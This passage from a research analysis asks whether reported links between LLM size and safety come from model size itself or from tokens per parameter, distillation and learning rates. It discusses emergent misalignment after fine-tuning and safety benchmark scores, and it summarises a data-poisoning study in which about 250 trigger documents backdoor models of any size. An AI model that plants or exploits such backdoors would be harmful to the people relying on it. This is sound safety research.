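Only the post-trained Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 had a statistically significant gap in both runs. GPT-4o, which the researchers estimate at 200B parameters, had a gap of 2.38. Across the 13 models, they report a correlation of 0.67 between size and the gap (p = 0.012) and conclude that emergent misalignment needs a minimum capacity. When they fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

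The result for code depends heavily on the largest models, as Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge. The averages in the table and GPT-4o's gap give a correlation of about 0.75 with the logarithm of size, slightly higher than the published figure. Among the nine models with 120B parameters or fewer, the correlation is 0.34, which could easily be due to chance.

The 200B threshold also depends on counting total parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein used the total for mixture-of-experts models because all the parameters might matter during fine-tuning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 22B active parameters per token for Qwen3 235B and 37B for the original DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3.1 also uses 37B, it and Qwen3 235B both have fewer active parameters than Llama 70B, and active size doesn't separate the models with a consistent gap from the rest. For the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models in the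 table, the correlation is 0.80 with total parameters and 0.49 with active ones.

### What the hidden variables explain

Training tokens per parameter track these results as closely as model size does. Here are the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models again, with the average gap over both runs.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, post-trained | 9,000 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 1,875 | +0.07 |
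| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 1,875 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3 30B, pretrained | 1,200 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 30B, post-trained | 1,200 | +0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained | 214 | +1.53 |
| Qwen3 235B, post-trained | 153 | +1.12 |

Training tokens per parameter fall with each increase in model size, so these data can't show whether larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment or heavily overtrained models are less prone to it. DeepSeek-V3.1 probably doesn't help separate the two explanations, because a corpus the size of Llama 3.1's would give it about 22 tokens per parameter, the lowest ratio of all.

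Distillation is easier to examine because the study includes models from before and after post-training. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 30B without a teacher and then distilled it from the 32B and 235B. If the tested model is the one in Alibaba's report, the two versions differ only in post-training by distillation. The average gap was 0.67 before distillation and 0.27 after. We would expect a smaller gap if distillation protected the student model, but the pretrained model's two runs differ by 0.66, so the drop could be noise.

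The medical experiment gives a little more support. The pretrained 30B stayed safe only until step 1, while the distilled version stayed safe until step 4. But Qwen3 235B, which had no larger Qwen3 model to be distilled from, also stayed safe until step 4, so ordinary post-training may delay misalignment as much as distillation does. All 12 models, including the distilled Qwen3 4B and 30B, became misaligned by the end.

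Distillation can't explain the trend among pretrained models, at least within the families whose developers describe their training. Their average gap is 0.07 at 8B, 0.67 at 30B, 1.53 at 70B and 1.82 at 671B, a steady rise of about 0.9 points per tenfold increase in size. Post-trained models instead show no gap above 0.3 up to 120B, and gaps of 1 to 4 points above that size. Post-training may be hiding the effect in smaller models, though each of the three larger pretrained models had a significant gap in only one of its two runs.

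One comparison that Schreiber and Goldstein cite as evidence of a size effect is between a teacher and its student. They report that Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on bad medical advice and found misalignment in about 42% of the 32B model's answers, compared with 0 to 9% of the 8B's. Alibaba post-trained the 32B mostly with reinforcement learning and then used it as one of the teachers for the 8B. The 8B also had four times as many tokens per parameter. The fourfold difference in size could still be the cause, but misalignment would then have to rise by 55 to 70 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, which is very steep. Measuring the 14B, which is also a student, would show whether the rate rises gradually or jumps between 14B and 32B.

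### Learning rates and the case for a real size effect

Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model, using standard scaling rules. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, its gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56, while it kept 97.7% of its skill at the task. That drop of 1.8 points is as large as the difference between the pretrained 8B and the pretrained 671B. Their scaling rules surely varied the learning rate by much less than the cut to 3% did, but any variation still affects the trend across sizes.

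Training every model for the same number of steps raises a similar issue, because a model that learns the task sooner spends longer training after it has learned it. Every open model trained for 43 steps, and the researchers saved copies along the way to see when misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8, the step of its last safe copy in both runs. The last safe copy of the pretrained Llama 70B came at step 28. Part of the size trend may therefore reflect learning speed, which Bowen and colleagues also give as one explanation for poisoned data.

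DeepSeek's results are still the best evidence that size has an effect of its own. Its pretrained version had the largest gap of any pretrained model, without any post-training that could have brought in a teacher's behavior. But the post-trained version, with the same size and pretraining, had a gap of 3.74, compared with 1.82 for the pretrained version. That difference of 1.9 points, due to post-training alone, is larger than the entire rise among the pretrained models. All the evidence above 235B comes from one developer, whose data and methods may differ from the others'.

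According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Dickson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend among smaller models, with larger models less misaligned in the range from 1B to 32B (correlation −0.63, p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein note that the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting such a trend, and that misalignment was rare throughout this range. Tokens per parameter could explain this trend too. If overtrained models lose their safety training more easily, the smallest members of a family would be the most misaligned after fine-tuning. Overtraining could thus easily explain either study's result after the fact, but the two explanations assume it has opposite effects.

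Differences in starting alignment seem unlikely to explain the size trend. Students could inherit high alignment scores from their teachers, and models that started with higher scores lost more alignment when they learned to write insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But the size trend uses the gap between the insecure and secure copies, and the starting score had no detectable relationship with that gap (a correlation of −0.15).

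### A plateau near 4 billion parameters

Deniz and colleagues assume that models in a family differ only in size. They report the same bend near 4B parameters in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they compare. Each overall score is an average over nine groups of tests. The table gives the scores for one family from each developer.

| Family | Overall score by size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | 1B: 63.9, 3B: 71.8, 8B: 72.8, 70B: 74.0 |
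| Gemma 3 | 1B: 61.1, 4B: 65.4, 12B: 69.4, 27B: 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B: 59.0, 2B: 63.5, 4B: 73.4, 9B: 74.9, 27B: 76.3 |

The Llama family's scores level off at 3B, where the training recipe also changes, since Meta pruned the 1B and 3B from the 8B. Per tenfold increase in size, the score rises by 16.6 points between the 1B and the 3B, but by only 2.3 between the 3B and the 8B. That could mean that size stops mattering, as Deniz and colleagues suggest, or that the 3B scores close to the 8B because it was pruned from the 8B and then trained to copy it.

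The steep part of the curve is harder to attribute to the training recipe, because the 1B and 3B have the same parent and the same teachers. Meta removed more of the network to make the 1B. Just over half of the 1B's shortfall comes from one group of tests that rewrites familiar text in unusual styles, on which the 1B scored 49.2 and the 3B scored 86.2.

Qwen3.5 shows a sharper bend at different sizes. Its score rises by 9.9 points between 2B and 4B, more than twice the rise between 0.8B and 2B. The next table breaks down the scores for the models on either side of the bend in both families. Higher scores are always better, so a high over-refusal score means that the model refuses few harmless requests.

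| Group of tests | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 43.9 | 56.9 | 55.7 | 65.1 |
| Code security | 62.9 | 70.0 | 59.9 | 71.5 |
| Fairness and bias | 52.4 | 65.7 | 47.0 | 59.3 |
| Hallucination | 66.6 | 62.0 | 37.9 | 68.8 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 58.3 | 55.4 | 62.8 | 98.6 |
| Privacy | 88.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| Robustness to unusual styles | 86.2 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
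| Over-refusal | 93.8 | 90.3 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Safety alignment | 94.3 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 |
| Overall | 71.8 | 72.8 | 63.5 | 73.4 |

Llama's plateau is partly an artifact of averaging. The 3B and 8B differ by an average of 7 points per group of tests, but the differences go in both directions and nearly cancel. The 8B is 13 points better on both adversarial robustness and fairness, and the 3B is almost 10 points better on privacy. A plot of fairness alone would show no plateau at 3B.

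In Qwen3.5, jailbreak robustness and hallucination account for three quarters of the rise between 2B and 4B. Jailbreak robustness rises from 62.8 to 98.6 over that step, then only to 99.5 at 27B. The safety alignment score falls by 11 points between 2B and 4B and stays between 85 and 87 at 9B and 27B. If the 4B model were more robust because it had become large enough to learn safe behavior, its safety alignment score should not have fallen.

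Most of that fall comes from two tests that use outside filters to look for toxic text. The 4B scored 41.0 and 29.5 on them and at least 98 on the other seven. The 2B averaged 96.3, so it must have scored at least 66 on each of the nine. The models therefore behave like two groups, with the 4B, 9B and 27B in one and the two smallest in the other. Alibaba may have post-trained the groups differently, or they may run with different default settings, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Deniz and colleagues give no training details for Qwen3.5, so both explanations are guesses, but a gradual effect of size fits these scores poorly.

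Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are useful comparisons because their developers describe the training recipes. Google used distillation for all four sizes of Gemma 3, and its scores rise almost as much from 4B to 12B (4.0 points) as from 1B to 4B (4.3 points), so a family with one recipe shows no clear bend at 4B. Qwen3's recipe changes between 14B and 32B, where its post-trained models switch from distillation students to teachers. The reported plateau is near 4B, well below that change, so distillation from a sibling model doesn't explain it. However, Qwen3's smaller models were trained on far more tokens per parameter, which could also bend the trend.

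The plateau coincides with a known change of training recipe in Llama, probably with an undocumented one in Qwen3.5, and with none in Qwen3. Two other studies found no clear link between size and safety. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) tested about 40 models in five languages and found a clearer trend among pretrained models than instruction-tuned ones. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in simulated conversations.

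### The same model before and after distillation

Deniz and colleagues also measured the effect of distillation at a fixed size, which was much larger than any of their size trends. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model.

| Group of tests | Llama 3.1 8B | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 |
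| Robustness to unusual styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Over-refusal | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| Overall | 72.8 | 50.9 |

Adversarial robustness fell by 54 points with distillation, but it rises by only 11 points from the ordinary 8B to the 70B. If a study of Llama used the distilled version as its 8B model, the overall score would appear to improve by 24.5 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 1.3 points if it used the ordinary 8B.

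Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to off-policy distillation without an on-policy phase. A student that trains only on R1's text learns to put nearly all its probability on the exact tokens R1 wrote. They argue that this makes its decisions abrupt, so a small change to the input can flip the answer. On-policy distillation would reduce this effect, but it requires the student and teacher to share a tokenizer, which R1 and these students don't.

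As further evidence, they compared the models' internal states on 50 adversarial prompts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The R1 student's similarity to the original Llama model averaged 0.09. A student made with IDA, a distillation method from the company Cogito that includes an on-policy correction, averaged 0.83.

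The tests with near-zero scores may not have measured robustness. The adversarial robustness tests are classification tasks with two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 47%. A score of 2.6% suggests that the student often gave no usable answer. Its score of 10% on ordinary sentiment questions in unusual styles also suggests this, because those questions weren't designed to fool a model. Deniz and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and a model trained to reason at length may have reached that limit before answering. The low similarity shows that distillation changed the model a lot, but not that the model became fragile.

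The collapse doesn't always happen. A student that DeepSeek made from Qwen3 8B scored 65.6 on adversarial robustness, in line with ordinary models of that size, while one made from a 14B Qwen model scored 7.9. The base model, the version of R1 or the training data could explain the difference.

The model families compared in size trends carry less of this risk because Google and Alibaba both trained their small models with off-policy distillation and then an on-policy phase. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on text from a larger model in the same family and reports no on-policy phase. The ordinary 8B still scored 56.9, so training on that text did not by itself cause a collapse.

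## Study designs that separate size from tokens and distillation

The published trends are hard to interpret because researchers tested models that others had trained. Researchers who train their own models can decide how many tokens each one gets and whether it is distilled from a teacher model. Most of the designs below need only small models, so university budgets can cover them.

### Families at a fixed ratio

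Bergsma and colleagues trained each of the five sizes in their Celerity family from scratch at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The table gives the pretraining tokens for all 15 models.

| Model | 20 per parameter | 80 per parameter | 234 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 5.4B | 21.7B | 63.4B |
| 500M | 10.1B | 40.2B | 117.8B |
| 900M | 18.1B | 72.5B | 212.3B |
| 1.8B | 36.2B | 144.8B | 424.0B |
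| 3.9B | 77.6B | 310.4B | 909.2B |

The trend within a column gives b_N, the effect of size at equal tokens per parameter. The trend within a row, where only the amount of training changes, gives b_R. The 300M model at 234 tokens per parameter, the 900M at 80 and the 3.9B at 20 also form a small constant-token family, since all three trained on 63 to 78 billion tokens. If the two effects simply add, the trend through those three models should be close to b_N − b_R.

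At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a model with a tenth of the parameters trains on a tenth of the tokens and so takes a hundredth of the compute. By the 6ND rule, the whole grid took about 3.9×10^22 operations, a thousandth of the compute Meta used to train its flagship. The three 3.9B models account for 77% of the grid's total. Adding one 39B model at 234 tokens per parameter would take 54 times as much compute as all 15 models combined.

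Training at high token-to-parameter ratios also takes a lot of compute. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained models at about 20 tokens per parameter, and its 8B run took about eight days on eight Nvidia B200 processors. Training at Llama 3.1 8B's ratio of 1,875 would take about two years on the same machine. Bergsma and colleagues stopped at 234 tokens per parameter because of diminishing returns. They estimated that a model trained at that ratio needs 62% fewer parameters than a compute-optimal model with the same loss, but 67% more compute. Doubling the compute again would save only another 11% of the parameters.

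Using the same training recipe at every model size is hard. Bergsma and colleagues divided each model's training loss by its final value and found that the curves for different sizes coincide if the models have the same tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same fraction of training over which the optimizer averages its past updates. That fraction depends jointly on the learning rate, the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and the batch size, so copying one of these settings across sizes can change it. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't coincide.

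These curves can also reveal faults that would otherwise look like effects of size. Celerity's 1.8B model diverged from the shared curve about 60% of the way through training because of a numerical error, but its raw loss didn't visibly rise until after 90%. The researchers fixed the error and restarted training from an earlier point.

Celerity's published scores come from seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense, so another team would have to add safety training and safety tests. No Celerity model was distilled from another model, and all are far less overtrained than the small Llama and Qwen models.

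*Neurograf v1* (2026) describes the opposite design. Its five Romanian-first models, from 160M to 6B parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order, so tokens per parameter fall from 791 to 22. This design gives a cleaner measure of b_N − b_R than Llama 3.1 does, because the training text and its order are known to be identical, but it can't separate the two effects. A team could separate them by later adding models at other token-to-parameter ratios. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) did this by pretraining extra overtrained models to extend an existing grid of 5M to 901M parameters.

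### Several token counts from one run

If a developer has released checkpoints, researchers can vary the token count at a single size without pretraining new models. However, the learning rate is usually still high in the middle of a run. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) confirms that with the common cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually until training ends, a run reaches the best loss for its token count only at the end. A checkpoint at 1 trillion tokens from a 3-trillion-token run therefore has a higher loss than a model whose run was planned to finish at 1 trillion. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining each of their small models in a separate run.

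The same 2024 paper describes a method that takes less compute than separate runs. The researcher keeps the learning rate constant, saves checkpoints along the way, and then continues training briefly from each one while lowering the rate to zero, a phase called a cooldown. A 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 46.2 on standard benchmarks with a cooldown over the last fifth of training, and 46.3 with a cosine schedule.

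Suppose a researcher wants one model at each of ten ratios, evenly spaced from 32 to 320 tokens per parameter. Ten separate runs would process 1,760 tokens per parameter in total, while one long run with ten cooldowns would process 608, about a third as many.

However, the cooldown can change later behavior. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained 1B and 8B models with and without lowering the learning rate. Without the decrease, the 8B model's loss was 0.127 higher than the best alternative's, but after instruction tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than the best alternative on an average of three tests, including TruthfulQA. The 1B model showed the same reversal, with an advantage of only 0.3 points.

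The branching design can test for this with little extra compute, because the researcher already has each model before and after its cooldown. If every branch's cooldown used the same number of tokens, the time spent at low learning rates would also stay constant, unlike in separate runs of different lengths. However, according to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), the best peak learning rate may depend on the planned number of tokens, so the rate used in one long run may suit some of its endpoints better than others.

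### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The clearest example of these designs in safety research is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study of pretraining data that an attacker has tampered with. Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that number of tokens. They trained each of the eight combinations of size and token count with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which makes 72 models.

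Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, and counted a rise of 50 as a working attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. The next table shows how much the two assumptions differ. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

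| Model | Pretraining tokens | Documents needed to poison 0.1% | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13B | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found that a 13B model was about as easy to poison as a 600M model. If attacks needed a fixed percentage of the training data, the 13B model would have been 22 times as hard to poison. An earlier study by Yiming Zhang and others could not have shown whether attacks need a fixed percentage or a fixed number of documents, because it trained every model size on the same number of tokens. With equal training data, 0.1% is the same number of documents for every model.

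A flat trend at a fixed ratio could still result from two effects that cancel. The 13B model may learn faster from each poisoned document, while its extra clean text dilutes them. The runs with half and double the tokens test dilution alone, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them. These runs make up half of the 72 models but under 5% of the compute, because they were needed only at the small sizes.

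Those runs cover only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. In another test, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9B Pythia model from three checkpoints, which had seen roughly 73 to 298 billion tokens. They used the same low learning rate for all three, so the checkpoints differed in little besides their earlier training. All three learned the backdoor, this time a switch from English to German, after four poisoned batches. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

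These results don't cover heavily overtrained or distilled models. The pretraining attacks also didn't persist through post-training in the small models tested, so the results are better evidence of how easily models learn a backdoor than of the risk in finished chatbots.

### Pairs with and without a teacher

To measure b_K directly, a researcher can train two models of the same size on the same tokens, one with a teacher and one without, and then give both identical safety training and tests. The pretraining could follow Lu and Liu, who trained each undistilled model on the same text, in the same order and from the same random seed, as its distilled counterparts. Google trained a pair like this while developing Gemma 2 but reported only ordinary benchmark scores.

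Even if an 8B teacher already exists, generating its probabilities for each token takes more compute than training a 1.7B student on them.

One pair of models can't show which feature of the teacher caused the difference. Lu and Liu also taught a 1.7B student with a teacher of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens and differing only in random seed. The student's benchmark accuracy still rose by 1.5%, so some of the gain from a large sibling doesn't come from its size. Adding a same-size teacher as a third model would be useful in a safety study, because it would show what distillation does when the teacher is no more capable than the student.

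### A 2-by-2 experiment

Crossing overtraining with distillation takes four models. In this sketch, each has 1 billion parameters and the teacher has 4 billion. The costs are scaled from *nanochat*, an open-source project for training small chatbots, which puts the cost of training a 1.9B model on 38 billion tokens at about $800.

| Tokens per parameter | No teacher | 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Model A, $220 | Model B, $520 |
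| 320 | Model C, $3,550 | Model D, $8,270 |

Training the teacher on 80 billion tokens would add $3,550, bringing the total to about $16,000. The researcher then gives all four models the same instruction tuning and safety training, and tests them before and after a round of harmful fine-tuning. This design allows four comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| C − A | Effect of 16 times the tokens, without a teacher |
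| B − A | Effect of a teacher on a compute-optimal model |
| D − C | Effect of a teacher on an overtrained model |
| (D − C) − (B − A) | Whether the teacher's effect depends on the token count |

The last comparison matters because the formula for the fitted slope assumes that the effects add. With 1,000 prompts per model and rates near 30%, its standard error is about 3 points, compared with about 2 for each of the other three. Random seeds add more variation, so each model needs several copies trained with different seeds. Three copies of all four models would bring the total to about $41,000.

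The experiment should give every model the same safety training at several learning rates. With a single rate, model C might look fragile only because that rate was too high for it. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a later, sharper checkpoint has the same kind of effect as raising the fine-tuning learning rate, and that a higher rate made models lose more of their general ability even when the fine-tuning loss was the same.

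The results could be used to correct a size trend in a released family. Suppose model C complies with 6 points more harmful requests than model A, which is 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens per parameter. Suppose also that compliance falls by 4 points per tenfold increase in size across the Llama 3.1 family, where tokens per parameter fall almost exactly in proportion as size rises. For each tenfold increase in size, the drop in tokens per parameter would then lower compliance by 5 points, so size itself would raise it by 1 point. This assumes that an effect measured at 1B also holds at 70B, which nobody has tested.

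The experiment does not measure the effect of size itself. Repeating it at 2B would cost about $40,000, but doubling the size is only 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so a trend of 10 points per tenfold increase would produce a 3-point difference. A ratio of 320 tokens per parameter may also be too low to reveal overtraining effects. Training models C and D at Llama 3.1 8B's ratio would cost about $69,000 in total.

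### Reanalyzing released families

For researchers who can't train their own models, the simplest step is to identify which released models are distilled students, drop them and refit the trend. In the Llama scores from Deniz and colleagues, the overall safety score rises by 4.7 points per tenfold increase in size across the four models from 1B to 70B. Without the two students, the pruned 1B and 3B, it rises by 1.3. But these are also the two smallest models, so dropping them could hide a real effect of size that is strongest in small models.

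Excluding distilled models often leaves too few to fit a trend, with only one pretrained model left in Gemma 2 and two post-trained models in Qwen3. The alternative is to fit only the distilled models, such as Qwen3's five dense students from 0.6B to 14B. Because all five were distilled, a trend across them can't come from comparing distilled models with non-distilled ones. But tokens per parameter still varies with size, and learning from the same teachers may flatten the trend.

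Researchers can use a whole model family to look for a step between the distilled students and the other models. In Gemma 2, they can check both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. A step caused by distillation in pretraining should appear in the pretrained versions. If it appears only in the instruction-tuned versions, something in post-training is a likelier cause.

The remaining option is to compare models of similar size from different families. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters pretrained without a teacher, Amber was trained on 190 tokens per parameter, OLMo-2 on about 560, Llama 3.1 on 1,875 and Qwen3 on 4,500. That is a 24-fold range at nearly constant size, but each model has a different developer and training corpus.

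*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) shows one way to limit this problem. It compares checkpoints from three groups of models within the first trillion tokens of training. Two of its three 7B models, Amber and Crystal, come from the same project, but Amber trained mostly on ordinary language and Crystal on a code-heavy mixture. The difference between them gives a rough idea of how much the training text matters on its own. If Llama and Qwen differ by no more than that, the difference would be weak evidence for an effect of tokens per parameter. The matched checkpoints haven't finished their learning-rate schedules, so this method also has the checkpoint problem.

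### Other horizontal axes

Plotting behavior against training compute instead of parameter count does not separate the effects of size and tokens, because compute depends on both. In a constant-token family, compute is proportional to size, so the plot looks the same. In a fixed-ratio family, compute grows with the square of size, so the slope halves. Models with different sizes and token counts can also have similar compute. For example, Celerity's 900M model at 234 tokens per parameter, its 1.8B at 80 and its 3.9B at 20 all took between 1.1 and 1.8×10^21 operations.

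Compute is least reliable for distilled models, because the usual count leaves out the teacher's compute. The next table shows three compute counts for Gemma 2 9B, assuming that the 27B model supplied the 9B model's targets for all 8 trillion tokens.

| What the count includes | Operations | Share of the 27B's own training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 9B | 4.4×10^23 | 21% |
| Also generating the teacher's probabilities | 8.8×10^23 | 41% |
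| Also training the teacher | 3.0×10^24 | 141% |

If the teacher's compute is counted, a distilled student has used more compute than its teacher. Bergsma and colleagues found that their models score about as well as distilled Gemma models for the compute used when only the student's training is counted, and better when the teacher's compute is included.

Plotting performance against loss works well for ordinary abilities, at least among models trained by plain next-token prediction. It works less well after fine-tuning, where the models with higher loss did better in Yano and colleagues' experiments. Distillation also breaks the link between loss and ability. When Lu and Liu used a 0.7B teacher to train a 1.7B student, the student's perplexity on unseen text from its training corpus got 0.3% worse, but its benchmark accuracy improved by 0.7%.

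Comparing models by a capability score, such as an average over benchmarks, has a related problem. Distillation raises capability, so a distilled model scores about the same as a larger model trained without a teacher. A comparison at equal capability would pair Google's distilled 400M model with its ordinary 1B model, and any difference in their safety would combine the effect of the teacher with the effect of 2.5 times as many parameters. This comparison would also remove any part of the size effect that works through capability, which may be the part a forecaster cares about most.

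Each axis can answer a question of its own, but none of them removes the need to know how each model was trained.

### What to report for each model

A paper on a size trend could let readers check for both hidden variables by listing a few facts about each model:

- **Parameters, and which ones count.** The total and active counts differ in mixture-of-experts models, and large embedding tables can matter as much. The model page for *d12 optimized 286m seed1*, a small research model, gives 286 million parameters in total but uses 110 million to calculate tokens per parameter. For its largest sibling the figures are 897 and 435 million, so the choice changes the ratio by a factor of 2.6 at one end of the family and 2.1 at the other.
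- **Pretraining tokens, and how exact the figure is.** Bergsma and colleagues left Llama 3 and Qwen3 out of their main comparison because the developers give only approximate or "up to" figures.
- **Any teacher, in pretraining and in post-training.** The entry should name the teacher and say whether the student learned from its text or its probabilities.
- **Starting weights.** A pruned model needs its parent's name and token count as well as its own.
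- **The learning-rate schedule.** For a checkpoint, this includes whether the rate had finished falling.
- **Fine-tuning settings and the score itself.** With the learning rate, the number of steps and each model's score, other researchers can refit the trend without the students or look for a step.
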